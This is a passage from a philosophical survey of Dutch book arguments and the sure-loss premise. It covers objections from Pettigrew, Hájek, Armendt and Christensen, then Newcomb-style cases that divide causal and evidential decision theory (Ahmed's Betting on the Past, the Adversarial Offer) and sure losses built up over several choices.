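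There is also reason to doubt the fifth premise, that nothing is wrong with Y's narrow desires. Suppose Z has the same two debts as the Kelly bettor and the same credence of 50% in heads. Whenever someone offers to cancel a debt in return for a payment, Z cares only about that debt and that payment, and she values the results as the Kelly bettor would. She therefore makes the same two payments and loses the same $16. Her credences are perfect and she maximises expected utility, so if her choices are irrational, Schwarz's fourth premise implies that her desires are too. It would be odd to condemn her desires but approve of Y's.

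Schwarz replies that the third premise is only about Y, and that it relies on the converse theorem that coherent agents who value every dollar equally never take a sure loss. Z values dollars unequally, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Even so, her case shows that caring about one bet at a time can produce a sure loss without bad credences. Anyone who thinks this caused Z's loss may suspect that it also caused Y's.

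### Joachim's bets

Pettigrew makes a more general objection in the blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*. A Dutch book argument needs a link between credences and bets that is weak enough to be true, but strong enough that bad bets reflect badly on the credences behind them. Pettigrew considers six versions of this link and argues that none meets both conditions.

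In the example, Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. These credences are incoherent, because she can't be both without being an astrophysicist. If he bets in line with them, he will pay £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if she is both, and sell a ticket for £40 that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist.

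| Sarah is | Ticket on "both", bought at £50 | Ticket on "astrophysicist", sold at £40 | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An astrophysicist and an activist | +£50 | −£60 | −£10 |
| An astrophysicist but not an activist | −£50 | −£60 | −£110 |
| Not an astrophysicist | −£50 | +£40 | −£10 |

On one view, having a credence guarantees that you will accept the matching bets, so someone who refuses them doesn't have the credence. De Finetti held something like this view. He thought a magnitude needed a practical definition of this kind to rise above "the level of verbal diarrhoea". If the view is right, Joachim's credences are bound to lead him into a sure loss when someone offers him the bets, and Pettigrew agrees that this would be enough to condemn the credences.

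However, the view is hard to believe. Pettigrew takes the objection from David Christensen, who argued in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) that betting is only one of a belief's many typical effects. Someone who is confident that his partner loves him may bet on it, but he will also feel happy and make plans for their future. A belief can remain when any of these effects is missing. Joachim is an example, because a 60% credence that Sarah is both things normally comes with at least a 60% credence that she is an astrophysicist, and in his case it doesn't. If he can have the first credence without the second, he can surely have a 30% credence that she is an astrophysicist and still be unwilling to sell tickets on it. He would then avoid every Dutch book, since they all require him to sell such a ticket. The laws of nature don't guarantee the bets either, because none of them would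 make him sell.

A weaker claim is that credences make the matching bets very likely. Pettigrew finds this believable but thinks it is too weak to show that the credences are irrational. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. Her credences add up to slightly less than 1, and the Dutch book against her requires 1,000 bets. If each credence independently has a 99% chance of leading her to make the matching bet, the chance that she makes them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. It is hard to see why such a small chance of making all the bets would make her credences irrational.

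This calculation depends heavily on the number of bets. Joachim has to make only two, and the same assumptions give a 98% chance that he makes both. Pettigrew's other point also applies to him. If someone reacted to falling in love by eating nothing but mud and leaves for a week, and became very ill, we would call his reaction irrational, but we wouldn't conclude that he should not have fallen in love. If credences merely tend to cause bets, perhaps Joachim's only fault is how he reacts to his credences.

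A natural reply is that betting on one's credences, unlike eating mud, is a reasonable response to them. Pettigrew therefore considers the claim that Joachim's credences rationally require him to make the bets, or at least permit him to. If they do, and the bets lead to a sure loss, his credences are irrational. But then rationality requires him to correct his credences and bet on the corrected ones, which will neither require nor permit him to take both bets. So if the argument succeeds, its premise that his original credences require or permit the bets is false.

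It seems a defender can avoid this objection by supposing, for the sake of argument, that Joachim's credences are rational. If he wants only money, it should then be permissible for him to make each bet, and therefore to make both. But it is not permissible for him to knowingly lose £10 or more for nothing, so his credences aren't rational. This version claims only that *rational* credences permit the matching bets, which is consistent with its conclusion. It answers Pettigrew's objection but not Schick's, because the step from permission for each bet to permission for both still relies on the package principle.

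The last possibility is that each credence gives Joachim some reason to bet, which other considerations might outweigh. Pettigrew accepts this, but points out that good beliefs can also give reasons that would lead to a sure loss if someone acted on each separately. Suppose you believe that a car is two years old and has done 200,000 miles. Its age is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and its mileage is a reason to sell it for £500. If you did both you would lose £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with either belief or with having both. You can avoid the loss by considering them together before you buy the car.

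Schwarz's argument doesn't fit any of the six versions very well, because Schwarz never claims that X's credences lead to bets. The argument requires only that someone with those credences *could* be an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money, and Schwarz stipulates that Y is one. This also answers the mud-eater example, since Y responds to her credences in what Schwarz takes to be the right way. But Pettigrew's car example is a problem for Schwarz too, because it is another case in which a person does badly by considering things separately, although their beliefs are fine.

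Philosophers also disagree about the link between credences and bets in arguments for other principles. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) discuss the principle that a coherent agent's credences must match her own estimates of her future credences. Defenders support the principle with a Dutch book, and critics object that this argument assumes the agent is certain what her credences are. Zollman and Dorst show that the dispute depends on whether agents who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences.

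### Sure gains

A bettor can also make money from incoherent prices. The weather bettor values the two tickets at $0.50 and $0.60, so she should be as willing to sell at those prices as to buy. If she sells both, she collects $1.10 and pays out $1, gaining ten cents whether or not it rains. At the horse race, the bettor gains ten cents if she sells the tickets on *A* and *B* for $0.40 and $0.20 and buys the one on "*A* or *B*" for $0.50.

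Hájek objected to the Dutch book argument in *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005). Whenever a set of bets at an agent's own prices is sure to lose her money, taking the other side of each bet at the same prices is sure to make her money. Coherent prices allow neither a sure loss nor a sure gain. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to avoid incoherent credences, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason to have them.

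The symmetry depends on considering only bets that the agent regards as exactly fair, meaning she would take either side. Hájek's repair is to include bets that she regards as better than fair, because someone who will pay $0.50 for a ticket will also pay $0.45.

With this change, coherent agents can also be certain to gain money. Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. She will buy the rain ticket for $0.55 and the no-rain ticket for $0.35, paying $0.90 for a guaranteed dollar. Sure gains are therefore no longer a special advantage of incoherence, but only incoherent agents can face sure losses, because the converse theorem covers favourable bets as well as fair ones.

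This restores the difference that the Dutch book argument depends on. It doesn't help with Schwarz's difficulty, because we still have to explain why an agent who cares about the total would take each bet in a losing package. Hájek's objection never threatened the sure-loss premise. The weather bettor could have made ten cents by selling both tickets, but that doesn't excuse buying them for $1.10.

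### Is the loss only a symptom?

Some philosophers think that focusing on the loss of money is a mistake, because a Dutch book reveals a fault that the agent would have even if nobody ever offered her a bet. Armendt describes the betting story as a drama that vividly illustrates this fault. Many familiar complaints about Dutch books, such as that cunning bettors are rare in real life, are about the drama and not the fault.

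Armendt thinks the fault is "divided-mind inconsistency", which the bettor at the horse race shows by putting two prices on the same payoffs. Someone whose credence in "it will rain or it won't" is 0.9 has a similar fault. She values a ticket that pays $1 either way at $0.90, although she presumably values a dollar at $1 and the ticket is just a dollar under another description.

Armendt thinks it is wrong to put two prices on one thing, but not because doing so costs money or frustrates the agent's goals. The rule against it is supposed to stand on its own, and Armendt doubts that anything more basic supports it. An agent who was offered a large reward for being inconsistent could have good practical reasons to accept, but her valuations would still be flawed. This view easily handles the case of the Frenchman. Hájek's sure gains are also unsurprising, since an agent who puts two prices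 on one thing can win or lose by it depending on which way she trades.

Christensen agrees that the loss is only a sign of the fault but disagrees about where the fault lies. If it lay in the agent's valuations, it would be a fault in her preferences, and *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* objects that beliefs are not preferences. Suppose a being represents the world in detail but doesn't want anything. If it is more confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and an activist than that she is an astrophysicist, something is surely wrong with its beliefs. It would be strained to explain this by saying that the being would value bets inconsistently if it ever came to want money. Christensen's later paper, *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), explicitly rejects Armendt's account for this reason.

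Christensen's own argument uses the "simple agents" mentioned earlier, who value money linearly and value nothing else. He assumes that a simple agent's credences justify her in regarding certain odds as fair, whether or not she does. A credence of two-thirds in a claim, for example, justifies her in being indifferent to a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $2 if it is false. A set of odds offered at the same time is defective if someone could combine bets at those odds into a package that logically guarantees her a loss. If her beliefs justify each of the odds in a defective set, the beliefs are defective too.

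This avoids both parts of Schwarz's difficulty. The simple agent cares about all her money, so a package that is sure to lose is bad by her own standards. She also doesn't have to accept any bets, so there is no need to explain why she would. The argument then depends on the last assumption, that if the odds don't fit together, neither do the beliefs that justify them.

The value of two things together isn't always the sum of their separate values. Christensen would normally give a lot for a roast duck, but much less with another roast duck already on the table, and the prizes of two bets can interfere with each other in the same way. Restricting the argument to simple agents, who value their millionth dollar as much as their first, removes that problem. An objection inspired by Maher remains. Suppose a simple agent is one-third confident in some proposition and one-third confident in its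 negation. If she sold a $1 ticket on each at those prices, she would collect about $0.67 and owe $1. Someone might insist that these odds are defective but her beliefs are fine. Christensen can't reply that the two credences ought to add up to 1, because the argument is supposed to prove that.

Christensen appeals to a more general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which people can share without any view on the additivity law. This appeal has some force. A critic might say that the agent has low credences on both sides because she has little evidence either way. But it would then be strange for her to regard a third of a dollar as a fair price for *selling* either ticket, so the critic should probably reject the link between credences and fair odds rather than the idea that faulty odds reveal faulty beliefs. Christensen doesn't claim the argument is conclusive, and expects people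 who reject probabilism to dispute some part of it.

Simple agents have never existed, but Christensen thinks their beliefs matter to the rest of us, for a reason that resembles Schwarz's second premise. The agent's simple values make the defect easy to see but don't create it, so we should expect to find it in anyone with the same credences, including people who dislike gambling.

Of these views, Armendt's comes closest to doing without the sure-loss premise. We could establish that the bettor at the horse race has two prices for one thing just by comparing the payoffs of the tickets, and if that is a fault in itself, it doesn't matter whether she would be irrational to accept a loss. But Armendt has little to offer someone who sees nothing wrong with having two prices. The obvious warning to a wealth-maximiser who thinks this way is that she could end up buying at the higher price and selling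 at the lower one, which is only persuasive if accepting a sure loss would be a mistake.

Christensen relies on the premise more directly. Nobody has to make a bet in the argument, but Christensen calls a set of odds defective because of what would happen to a simple agent who bet at them. If she could sometimes reasonably take a package that she knew would leave her poorer than declining it, the odds would not be defective for allowing such a package. The argument therefore still depends on the judgement that someone who wanted only money would be wrong to choose the loss.

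## Losses that are certain given the choice but not in every state

The sure-loss premise doesn't cover losses that are certain only given the choice, such as the loss from buying a ticket on "I will buy no bets today". Some of these losses are awkward for the premise's defenders, because the dominance reasoning that counts against buying the weather tickets seems to support taking the losing bet.

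### Newcomb's problem

These cases derive from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

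| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks options by their expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability given that the agent chooses that option. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, and Kment calculates in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that this option is worth $990,000 on this theory, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes.

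Causal decision theory ranks options by what choosing them would bring about. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so the agent uses the same probability, *q*, whichever option she is assessing. Taking the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is always worth $1,000 more. In general, for an option *A*:

- Evidential value of *A* = the sum, over all states *s*, of *P*(*s* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *s*)
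- Causal value of *A* = the sum, over all states *s*, of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*A*, *s*)

Here *u*(*A*, *s*) is the value of choosing *A* in state *s*, and *P*(*s* | *A*) is the probability of *s* given that she chooses *A*. The causal formula requires states that her choice doesn't affect. The two theories agree about ordinary bets, because buying a ticket on rain gives the buyer no evidence about the weather.

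Causal theorists often argue that if the agent in Newcomb's problem could see inside the opaque box, she would want both boxes whatever she saw, so it seems she should take both without looking. Evidential theorists answer that people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with a million. Nobody in this problem loses money, so it doesn't test the sure-loss premise.

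### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, devised a related case, *Betting on the Past*, in which someone does lose money. As *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes it, the agent is certain of determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any past time together settle everything she will do. She has to take one of two bets on *P*, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, was one that, given the actual laws, determines her to take Bet 2 now.

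| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 in both columns, and nothing she does now can affect the distant past. If her credence in *P* is *p*, the causal value of Bet 1 is 11*p* − 1 dollars and the causal value of Bet 2 is 11*p* − 10 dollars. A causal theorist should therefore take Bet 1 whatever *p* is.

But if she takes Bet 1, the past didn't determine her to take Bet 2, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she gains $1. She knows this in advance, so she is certain that the table's +$10 and −$10 results will not happen. The evidential value of Bet 1 is therefore −$1, and that of Bet 2 is +$1.

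The sure-loss premise doesn't rule out Bet 1, because the bet makes a profit in one of the two states. Dominance even supports taking it. Yet anyone who takes it is certain to lose a dollar, and Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could take as much money as he liked from such a person by repeating the offer.

A causal theorist can explain why the loss doesn't bother her. As she becomes sure that she will take Bet 1, her credence in *P* falls to zero. She then expects to lose $1, but she thinks Bet 2 would have lost her $10. She sees her position as much like that of the bettor who paid $10 to cancel a $100 obligation. If she takes Bet 2 instead, she gains $1 but thinks she passed up $10.

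Most people don't find this persuasive. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. That included the causal theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The poll was informal, but the result is striking because many thoughtful people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed also compares Bet 1 to a bet against the laws of nature. Causal theorists usually imagine acting differently by keeping the past as it was and supposing a tiny violation of the laws just before the choice. On this picture, someone determined to take Bet 2 could have won $10 on Bet 1 only if the laws had failed. Taking Bet 1 is then like staking $1, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will be violated in the next five minutes, while being certain that they won't be.

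Unlike the agent in Ahmed's case, who can't refuse both bets, Simone in Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) can decline to bet. She believes in determinism and is 99% confident of a proposition *H* about the past. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that *H*, together with the laws, determines that she will not bet, so if she does bet, *H* is false and she loses $10. Yet the causal value of betting, calculated with her present credence in *H*, is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90.

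Betting doesn't dominate refusing here, since refusing is better if *H* is false. The causal theorist's recommendation to bet is also unstable. If Simone became sure that she was going to bet, she would become sure that *H* was false, and then even a causal theorist would favor refusing.

### Should some outcomes be left out?

The trouble arises because the agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they determine what she does. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that she can't hold both fixed while imagining different choices. Causal theorists who want to recommend Bet 2 have proposed several ways around this.

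Sandgren and Williamson propose that an agent should give no weight to an outcome that she knows would require violating the laws. This leaves only a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 gain for Bet 2. Simone can rule out winning the car for the same reason. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor might be wrong, so every outcome keeps its weight and the agent takes both boxes.

Ahmed had already objected to a reply like this, arguing that a causal theory has to give weight to all four outcomes because it is about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. Sandgren and Williamson answer that a theory can use non-causal facts to decide which outcomes to consider, as long as it weighs the rest causally. This seems fair, but their rule needs a cut-off. Suppose the agent is only 99% sure that the winning outcome of Bet 1 would break the laws. If she may exclude only outcomes she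 is certain are unlawful, this one counts again and she should take Bet 1. If 99% is enough to exclude it, one can ask why 98.99% is not, a question Sandgren and Williamson leave open.

Kment avoids a sudden switch by averaging two evaluations. On this view, the agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't affect. She should evaluate her options evidentially on the assumption that those facts determine her choice, and causally on the assumption that they don't. She then weights each evaluation by how likely she thinks its assumption is. Someone who is certain of determinism therefore takes Bet 2. Kment accepts that the theory requires restricting the dominance principle and that it also disagrees with orthodox causal decision theory about some versions of Newcomb's problem.

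Another response is that the agent in Betting on the Past faces no real decision. The decision theorist James Joyce holds that when each state in the table allows only one act, the agent can find out what she will do but has nothing to choose between. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which Barbara and Ian can each take a gamble or play safe. Each possible past settles what they do. Barbara is practically certain that the past is one in which the gamble loses $100, while Ian is practically certain that it is one in which the gamble wins $200. Barbara clearly should play safe and Ian should gamble, so it would be odd to have no advice for either of them.

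Ahmed also offers a version without determinism, because one might conclude that people cannot choose freely if determinism is true, and that the original case therefore tells us nothing about rational choice. The first bet wins $3 if a proposition *Q* about the past is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if *Q* is true and loses $3 if it is false. The laws now involve chance, and given these laws, the agent is 20% confident of *Q* if she takes the first bet and 80% confident if she takes the second. The first bet is $2 better whether or not *Q* is true, but if she takes it, she has an expected loss of 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3, or $0.20. If she takes the second, she has an expected gain of 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3, also $0.20.

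### Are the counterfactuals misread?

Some causal theorists think the error is the claim that Bet 1 would have won $10 if the agent had taken it when *P* was true. McNamara argues in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that what we hold fixed when we assess such claims depends on the question at issue. Suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" sounds true because we hold the result of the toss fixed.

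In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and holding the answer fixed favours taking both boxes. McNamara finds two competing questions in Betting on the Past. One is whether the past was as *P* describes it, and holding the answer fixed favours Bet 1. The other is whether the laws hold without exception. If they do, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 gains $1. The agent can't hold both answers fixed, so McNamara's theory gives neither priority. The bets then have values of about −$1 and +$1, as they do on the evidential theory.

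A natural objection is that the same approach favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent holds fixed whether the predictor was right. McNamara answers that whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent does, so she can't hold it fixed as a background fact. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the advice depend on judgements about which questions are relevant.

Other philosophers change the theory of counterfactuals more directly. Suppose that if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. A causal theory based on counterfactuals then recommends Bet 2, as *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* observes in discussing work by Cian Dorr. But Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws are such that yesterday's actual state determines the agent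 to take Bet 2. If she holds the laws fixed, Bet 1 is again better whether the proposition is true or false, yet she is certain to lose $1 by taking it. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different.

There is a limit to what any repair of this kind can do. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, considers every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it, however the theory understands "supposition". Let *D* be a deterministic theory of the laws that the agent thinks is probably true. Let *H* say that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was one that, given *D*, determines her to raise her hand now. Elga describes two problems:

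- In the first, she raises her hand to bet that *D* is true and keeps it down to bet that *D* is false. She should surely raise it.
- In the second, she gets a large prize if *H* is true, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Whether *H* is true is already settled, so the reasoning behind taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem tells her to keep it down.

No theory of this kind gives both answers. For the second answer to be right however small the bonus is, *H* must be at least as probable on the supposition that her hand stays down as on the supposition that she raises it. But if her hand stays down and *H* is true, *D* must be false, and if she raises it and *D* is true, *H* must be true. Writing *P*(down) and *P*(up) for the probabilities on the two suppositions, we get:

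*P*(down)(*D* is false) ≥ *P*(down)(*H*) ≥ *P*(up)(*H*) ≥ *P*(up)(*D* is true)

So betting against *D* by keeping her hand down is at least as likely to succeed as betting on *D* by raising it, which contradicts the first answer. Elga's second problem has the same structure as Betting on the Past, and he thinks causal theorists are under pressure to follow dominance in it, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

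Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, keeps both answers by denying that the agent has the same credences in the two problems when she acts. Because the prizes differ, thinking about them can make her more confident that she will raise her hand in one problem and less confident in the other, which changes her credence in *H*. The proof assumes a single set of credences, so it doesn't apply. This may save causal decision theory from inconsistency, but it doesn't make Bet 1 more attractive, because Fusco still follows dominance in the second problem.

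### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example of this problem that involves money and doesn't depend on determinism. It needs only a fairly good predictor, and the agent can decline to bet at no cost.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The seller can predict the outcome of any random method the buyer could use to choose.

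| The seller predicted | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| Box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| No purchase | +$2 | +$2 | $0 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so the expected payoff of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1, or −$0.25. An evidential theorist therefore declines to buy.

A causal theorist starts from her present credences *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ that the seller predicted she would buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Each box contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so the probability of money is *p*₀ + *p*₂ for box 1 and *p*₀ + *p*₁ for box 2. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it.

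The reasoning resembles Elga's earlier argument that at least one of two opposite bets on rain is worth taking, whatever the agent's credence is. But here, buying a box is evidence that it's empty. Once she has paid, the causal theorist agrees with the seller that her box is worth only $0.75 on average, and she wishes she had bought the other one.

The buyer might still make a profit if the seller's predictions are 75% accurate, but if they are perfect, the box she buys is always empty and she is certain to lose $1. The table and the causal calculation stay the same, so a causal theorist still values one of the boxes at $0.50 or more above its price, even though she could keep her dollar by declining.

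Neither buying a box nor declining dominates the other. Each box loses money if the seller predicted that she would choose it and makes a profit in the other two states, so the sure-loss premise doesn't apply either. In one respect this case is therefore worse for the causal theorist than Betting on the Past. There she can at least say that Bet 1 is better whatever the past was like, but she can't say that about either box here.

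The seller can expect to profit without inside information of the kind a bookmaker would have if he already knew the result of a race. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a third person could make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller would then know no more about their contents than the buyer does, but the buyer's expected loss would be the same.

### Choosing at random

The buyer wouldn't lose money on average if the seller couldn't predict which box she would pick. Suppose she picks by tossing a fair coin, and the seller can't foresee how it will land. If the seller predicted a purchase, one box is empty and the other contains $3, so she gains $0.50 on average. If the seller predicted no purchase, she gains $2.

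Being unpredictable without a coin is harder, because the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in each box instead of $3. The buyer then loses $1 − 0.4 × $2.25, or $0.10, on average, while the causal value of at least one box is still $0.125 or more. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are often this predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its code could predict its choice perfectly.

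Even if the buyer has a coin, orthodox causal decision theory doesn't require her to use it. The causal value of tossing the coin is the average of the values of the two boxes, so it can't exceed the value of the better box. If she thinks the boxes are equally good, the theory permits her to toss the coin, but it also permits her to pick the box that comes first alphabetically.

Some causal theorists therefore also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best to an agent who is sure she will make it. Without a coin, the buyer has no ratifiable option. If she is sure she will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If she is sure she will decline, both boxes look full, so buying looks better. With an unpredictable coin, choosing each box with a probability of 50% is ratifiable and makes her money.

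The seller can respond by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* the buyer to lose, so a causal theorist chooses a box directly and has an expected loss again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting every kind of random choice, including one that the buyer makes in her head, is harder than predicting a deliberate choice.

A buyer with imprecise credences has another way to avoid the loss. Suppose she takes seriously two probability assignments, one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by whichever assignment makes it look worse. Both purchases then look bad, so she declines. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities. The same caution could make an agent offered both of Elga's bets miss a sure $5 gain, but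 here it saves the buyer money because she can't buy both boxes.

### Which version of the premise each side can accept

There are two ways to state the premise for these cases. The first, used so far, compares payoffs state by state, in states that the agent's choice doesn't influence.

The second compares what the agent is certain of on the supposition that she makes each choice:

*It is irrational to make a choice if one is certain of losing money given that choice, and certain of not losing money given some other available choice.*

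An evidential theorist can accept the second version without exceptions, because the first choice has a negative evidential value and the other has a value of at least zero. An orthodox causal theorist who values money linearly has to reject it, because she takes Bet 1 and buys a box from the perfect seller. If she excludes unlawful outcomes, as Sandgren and Williamson suggest, she can accept it for Betting on the Past. Whether she can accept it for the perfect seller depends on whether she also excludes outcomes that would make an infallible prediction false. Sandgren and Williamson take no position on similar cases involving oracles.

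The causal theorist can accept the first version, since she uses the same probabilities for the states whichever option she considers. The evidential theorist can't accept it. Suppose that yesterday a perfect predictor charged the agent's account $100 if he predicted that she would refuse to pay him $10 today, and nothing if he predicted that she would pay.

| | He charged her $100 | He charged her nothing |
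|---|---|---|
| Pay $10 | −$110 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$100 | $0 |

Paying loses money in both states, refusing is $10 better in each, and nothing she does today can change yesterday's charge. Paying is therefore an avoidable sure loss by the first version. But an evidential theorist pays, because she is certain to lose $10 if she does and $100 if she doesn't. Unlike the driver, who could say that paying for parking prevented a fine, she can't say that paying prevented the charge, and a causal theorist will think she has wasted $10.

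Both sides can accept the first version when, as with the weather tickets, the worst result of the alternative is better than the best result of the package. No causal or evidential connection between the choice and the state can then make the package better. They can also agree whenever the choice neither affects the states nor gives the agent evidence about them, even if the alternative's payoff varies. The usual arguments for the laws of probability use bets on horses and the weather, which are normally like this, so those arguments don't depend on who is right about Newcomb's problem.

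## Sure losses built up over several choices

Causal and evidential theorists can agree that someone who wants only money should not choose a certain loss of $15 over a certain gain of $25. But an agent who makes two choices at different times can end up with the $15 loss without comparing those two results. Each choice may look sensible when she makes it, even though the two together guarantee the loss. To decide whether she is irrational, we have to know whether to judge the whole sequence of choices or only each choice by itself.

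### A planned change of mind

The simplest example involves no predictor. On Monday an agent is 50% confident that a company will report a profit on Tuesday (*E*). She is 80% confident that, if it does, its shares will rise by Friday (*H*). According to conditionalisation, the usual rule for learning from evidence, she should become 80% confident of *H* if she learns *E* and nothing else. She plans to become 60% confident instead, and an opponent knows her plan.

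On Monday the opponent sells her two tickets at prices she considers fair:

- A conditional ticket on *H* costs $0.80. It pays $1 if *E* and *H* are both true, and nothing if *E* is true and *H* is false. If *E* is false, she gets her $0.80 back.
- A ticket on *E* costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if *E* is true.

If the company reports a profit, the opponent comes back on Tuesday and buys a $1 ticket on *H* from her for $0.60, which she now considers a fair price.

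| State | Conditional ticket | Ticket on *E* | Tuesday's sale | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* and *H* are true | +$0.20 | +$0.10 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| *E* is true, *H* is false | −$0.80 | +$0.10 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| *E* is false | $0 | −$0.10 | No sale | −$0.10 |

If *E* is true, she has in effect bought a ticket on *H* for $0.80 and sold it for $0.60, and the small ticket on *E* makes up half of the difference. If *E* is false, she loses only the price of the small ticket. In general, if her credence in *E* is *e* and she plans to move from *c* down to *d*, the opponent can guarantee himself a profit of *e* × (*c* − *d*). If she plans to move up, he trades in the opposite direction. He has to know on Monday which way she will move in order to choose the right side of the bets.

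She does not choose a sure loss over something certain to be better on either day. Monday's tickets make a profit of $0.30 if *E* and *H* are both true. On Tuesday, selling fixes her loss at $0.10, but keeping the tickets would cost her $0.70 if the shares fell. She could have avoided the loss by refusing every offer, but that would have required choices on both days.

Like the three strangers at the horse race, two people with different credences could lose this money between them without either being irrational. The agent is easier to criticise because she herself already plans on Monday to sell for $0.60 a ticket that she thinks will be worth $0.80 if the time comes to sell it. If she merely expected to change her mind, because she knew she would be exhausted on Tuesday, the bets would lose the same ten cents, but her opinions on Monday might be faultless.

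### Looking ahead

The agent knows her plan as well as the opponent does. If he will return on Tuesday only when she buys on Monday, she can see that buying will cost her ten cents and refusing will cost nothing. She should therefore refuse the first deal, even though she considers both prices fair.

The opponent can get around this by promising to come back whatever she does. Even if she refuses on Monday, she will sell the ticket on *H* if the company reports a profit. By her Monday credences, that gives her a 40% chance of losing $0.40 and a 10% chance of gaining $0.60, for an expected loss of $0.10. If the opponent takes a cent off the price of Monday's tickets, buying them gives her a certain loss of $0.09 instead. This time she accepts the sure loss because she foresees what she will do later. Like the bettor who paid $10 to cancel a $100 obligation, she pays to get rid of a risk, but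 her risk comes from her own later choice.

These two versions suggest testing whether some first step is certain to leave her richer, given what she will do later. When the opponent's return depends on her, refusing is certain to leave her richer, so buying is already irrational under the sure-loss premise. When he will return anyway, refusing might leave her forty cents down or sixty cents up, so the premise rules out nothing she can do on Monday. Anyone who calls her irrational in this case has to say that she should have chosen a better sequence. The cases philosophers argue about most are like this second version.

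### Ahmed's insurance

Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes a case in which a causal theorist seems to choose a bad sequence. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer changes the payoffs so that the bad sequence loses money. In the first stage, the agent takes either an opaque box alone or the opaque box and a transparent one containing $10. A reliable predictor put $50 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone. If he expected her to take both, he put in a bill for $50, which she has to pay.

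In the second stage, before she looks inside, the agent has to bet on whether the predictor was right. She can bet that he was right, which wins her $25 or loses her $75, or that he was wrong, which wins her $75 or loses her $25.

| Sequence | The opaque box holds $50 | The opaque box holds a $50 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet "right" | +$75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet "wrong" | +$25 | +$25 |
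| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | +$135 | −$65 |

The second sequence ensures a gain of $25, and the third ensures a loss of $15. A causal theorist may well end up with the third. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she will bet in the second stage that the prediction was right, as Spencer thinks any sane decision theory recommends. She knows this in the first stage, so she compares the first sequence with the third. Taking both boxes will cost her $15. If she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold the money or the bill, taking it alone is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125, or −$25, so she takes both.

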